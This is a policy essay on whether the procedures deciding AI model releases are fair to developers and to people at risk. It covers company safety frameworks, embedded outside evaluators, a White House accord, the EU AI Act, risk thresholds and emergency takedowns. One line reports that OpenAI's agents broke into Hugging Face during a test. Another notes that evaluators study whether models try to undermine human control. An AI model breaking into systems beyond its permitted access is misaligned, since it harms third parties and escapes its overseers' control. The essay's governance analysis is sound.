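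OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra does little to show that the company's procedure was fair. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Everyone in this chain is part of OpenAI, and they had an interest both in releasing the model and in avoiding blame if it caused harm. Nobody outside the company had a right to argue for or against release. The people at risk would have had no more say if the leaders had released the model.

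OpenAI has a further check, a nonprofit with authority over certain safety decisions under commitments the company made to state attorneys general when it restructured. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) says there are early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight these commitments were meant to secure. Even if it exercised that oversight, it would rely on the same sources of information as the company, and the people at risk don't choose its board.

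By November OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*. That could be consistent with its handling of GPT-6.1, since the company may have fixed what was wrong with that model. To check, an outsider would need to know which tests GPT-6.1 failed, how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same tests, and whether OpenAI changed the pass mark between the two.

A model can put the public at risk before anyone has approved its release. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers some internal uses as well as public releases.

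Version 3.0 of Anthropic's own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in February 2026. It requires the company to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders review some of these reports. Under the policy's 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions after informing the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that owns no shares in the company and helps choose the board. Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously. Version 3.0 still leaves the decision with the company. Employees can object internally and reviewers can criticise a report, but neither can stop a release.

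The new version also dropped a promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The limit now depends partly on what rivals do, and the company's judgement of its own lead affects whether the limit applies. Anthropic can argue that pausing alone would protect nobody, since a less careful rival would take its place, and it may be right. But people reassured by the old promise had no say in whether to drop it.

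Publishing a policy at least lets people notice such a change. But Anthropic at first concealed from users when some of Fable 5's safeguards were operating. After researchers protested, it apologised and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Users could complain effectively because they had noticed the problem and could take their business elsewhere, but people at risk from a model they don't use have neither advantage.

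### Embedded evaluators

Outside checks could make up for some of these weaknesses. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with as much access as an employee has, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its part in OpenAI's safety agreement with four groups. Six staff from Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, are to spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice if they did. The other groups are METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement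 learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from a report, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers will therefore know that some information is missing, even if they don't know what it is.

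Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, they can talk only to certain staff, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes quoted Apollo's head of research in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* as saying the company treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training".

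A developer has legitimate reasons to limit access, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing theft of its models. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and had to agree to what they could examine, as if a defendant chose the expert witnesses and negotiated which exhibits they could see. The evaluators' findings could still be accurate, especially if they are damaging to OpenAI. A favourable report will be worth less, because readers will wonder about what the evaluators did not examine.

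Even with complete access, embedded evaluators would mostly improve knowledge of what harm a model could do. They have no special authority to decide how much harm is acceptable, and they don't represent the people who would suffer it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions. An outsider would then see more of how those decisions are made, but would have no part in making them.

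### The accord, Illinois and the European Union

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to make sure the controls work, and accept independent outside checks. The accord is one page long and voluntary. The president called it "morally binding", but that adds little to the fairness of the procedure, because nobody can appeal to a court when a company breaks a moral promise.

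The administration may add to the present procedures. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. Clayton is considering whether to make companies report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He may also let industry leaders set up a body to write their own safety standards, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body could apply the same rules to every developer, which would address one of the complaints about the June directive, but it would not help people at risk if the six companies ran it among themselves.

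Illinois has put audits of AI developers into law, which improves on the accord because a company can't simply withdraw from a legal duty. How much the audits protect people depends on the standard the auditor uses. If the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own policy, a company whose policy allows a high risk will pass, while another will fail for slightly exceeding a strict limit it set itself.

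The European Union has the most developed procedure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, and it can challenge a decision in the European courts.

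A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance what level of severe risk they will accept, must not go ahead if a model exceeds it, and must send the Commission a report on each model. The developer still proposes the level, but must now justify it to an authority that can disagree.

This is much fairer to a developer than a telephone call with a 90-minute deadline. It also gives people at risk some protection. Elected representatives passed the Act, and independent scientists can warn the Commission about a model. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the rules, but not about a lawful release they think is too dangerous. People outside Europe had no vote on the Act, although an epidemic or a cyberattack could reach them just as easily.

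### Fairness to developers and fairness to people at risk

The table applies the earlier checklist to each group separately.

| Feature | Developers | People at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial decider | In June, an administration already in dispute with Anthropic decided | Companies that profit from a release usually decide |
| Hearing | Anthropic talked to officials, who gave it only verbal evidence | American developers needn't consult them |
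| Rules fixed in advance | The EU has published rules, but the United States had no published test in June | Developers mostly write their own risk limits and can change them |
| Similar treatment of similar cases | Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request | Some may bear a risk without sharing the benefits |
| Public reasons | The press, not the government, revealed what was in Lutnick's letter | They can read what companies publish, sometimes with parts removed |
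| Appeal | European courts can review the Commission, but Lutnick's department would have reviewed its own ban | They can complain of broken rules in the EU |
| Enforcement | The government could punish Anthropic for disobeying | The accord relies on companies to keep their word |

Developers have the stronger grievance about June, but people at risk have a more lasting one. If Congress passed a law with a clear threshold, proper notice and an independent appeal, that would resolve Anthropic's main complaints, but the public might still have no say in choosing the threshold.

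A single decision can also be fair in one of these two senses but not the other. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, no developer suffered an injustice, because the company made the decision itself, but everyone else had to depend on its good judgement. The June directive could have protected the public from a real danger while treating Anthropic badly.

Fairness to developers matters when lives are at stake, because treating them unfairly can harm the public. This holds even if a company has a weaker claim to fairness because it isn't a person and its owners chose a business that can endanger others. After the June directive, someone told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. A company that expects to lose its product for annoying an official will learn to please officials. If any reported weakness can lead to a ban, the company also has less reason to look for weaknesses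 or report them.

### Whether a fair procedure can make a release acceptable

Suppose a country corrected all these faults, so that a panel including people at risk heard both sides, published its reasons, and applied the same rules to every company. If the panel approved a model, would that make the release acceptable?

A fair procedure can arguably settle how much risk a released AI model may carry, but only within an allowed range. Suppose the highest limit a panel may set is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing thousands of deaths. The lowest is 1 in 10 million, because a stricter limit would deny people nearly every useful model. If the panel chooses 1 in 100,000, a citizen who preferred 1 in a million can't show that this is unjust, and a company that preferred 1 in 20,000 has to accept it.

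The panel's decision doesn't change how dangerous the model is. If evaluators misread their evidence and estimate the risk at 1 in 200,000 when the evidence supports 1 in 1,000, the release falls outside the acceptable range. Perhaps nobody is to blame, as in a wrongful conviction after a fair trial, but the panel should withdraw its approval as soon as someone finds the mistake.

Poor evidence also reduces what the panel can fairly decide, because a choice that looks open may already be unsafe. To be sure of keeping the real risk below 1 in 10,000, the panel must insist on an estimate below 1 in 300,000 if estimates could be wrong by a factor of 30. If they could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, it must insist on one below 1 in 10 million, which leaves it nothing to choose.

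The panel must also have actually met. A company can't defend a release by saying that a fair panel would probably have approved it, just as Anna couldn't excuse her theft by pointing to fair bets that never took place.

### Catastrophic harm

Someone may object that no procedure could justify risking thousands of lives. Several features that make a procedure fair depend on being able to correct mistakes. A patient can appeal against a health fund's decision and perhaps get the next operation, and a wrongly convicted prisoner can be freed. People who die in an engineered epidemic can't appeal, and an apology would do little to make up for the survivors' losses.

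Defenders can reply that societies already accept small chances of great disasters. For example, a government may fairly decide to build a dam even though it could burst and flood a town.

That reply is convincing for dams because engineers have long experience of how they fail. It is weaker for a new kind of AI model, whose risk the panel may be unable to estimate within a factor of 1,000. The objection therefore gives the panel reason to prefer decisions it can reverse, though it doesn't show that the risk must be zero. Anthropic was able to cut off its users less than five hours after receiving Lutnick's letter because they reached Fable 5 through computers that it controlled or could cut off. Once a developer lets people download a model and run it themselves, nobody can recall every copy. A panel may fairly approve a release that the developer can cut off on weaker evidence than it would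 need for a downloadable model.

Small risks can add up across a panel's approvals, as they can across rival companies. If a panel approves 50 models a year, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years is about 5 per cent (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). The panel therefore also needs a limit on the models' total risk.

### People left out of the procedure

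People who had no place in the procedure have a different objection. Leah, whose doctor never put her on the waiting list, could complain even if the hospital tossed its coin fairly between Maya and Joe. Similarly, a fair hearing for Anthropic before the Commerce Department would not have given a hearing to someone in Kenya whose bank an attacker might rob with the model's help. She might equally have wanted to use the model to defend the bank, and the directive denied her access because she was a foreigner.

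Eight billion people can't all take part in a decision, so representatives would have to speak for most of them. Governments represent their own citizens. The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. This is better than consulting only companies, but the task force can ignore what it hears, and the list doesn't include foreigners. A panel could also include ordinary people chosen by lot from several countries, or a public advocate to argue for those who would bear the risk without using the model.

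People who bear the risk of a release but had no say in the risk limit, directly or through a representative, can still object to a release that makes them better off. Their complaint is weaker if the evidence of benefit is good. But within the allowed range, the only justification for a limit of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million was that it came from a fair procedure. If the procedure excluded the people who bear the risk, the limit is simply what other people preferred. The release may still be within the range and do more good than harm, but the developer can't justify it to the excluded people by appealing to the procedure.

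### Speed and secrecy

Governments have a good reason not to follow every item on the checklist in an emergency. If attackers are already using a way past a model's safeguards, a ten-day hearing gives them ten more days to use it, and publishing the evidence could teach other attackers the same method. *The Once and Future Fable 2* argues that a developer should shut down a whole service if it can't obey an urgent order any other way. The essay also concludes that governments should work out beforehand how to take a model down, because otherwise they may do it badly.

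The need for speed supports a quick first decision, but it doesn't excuse officials from hearing the developer later or from testing its claim that other models give the same help. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a reported serious danger is real, and that if it is, the model does 50 units of harm each day it stays online. Shutting it down does users 1 unit of harm a day. Officials should shut it down at once, because the expected harm of leaving it online is 5 units a day (0.1 × 50). If tests then bring the chance below 2 per cent, that expected harm falls below 1 unit a day, and officials should restore access.

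European law already lets an authority act without a hearing if the matter is too urgent, but the authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what it did. The June directive resembled this procedure in practice, since technical talks began within days and eventually changed the result. But Anthropic had to rely on the officials' willingness to talk, because Lutnick had set no date for a review.

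Officials may need to hide how someone got past a model's safeguards, but they can still publish the law they are using, the kind of harm they fear, and the level of danger at which they will act. Courts have found partial solutions for evidence that the government can't publish. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues against the government on behalf of someone who can't see it. However, the advocate usually can't discuss that evidence with that person. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which severely restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must still be told enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate.

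A similar advocate could test the government's evidence against a model, and another could speak for the people at risk, who might want a longer ban than the government does. If the government had to act quickly, it could suspend the model first and appoint both advocates the next morning, as long as the suspension ended after a week or two unless someone independent renewed it. Lutnick's order had no such time limit and was to last "until further notice".
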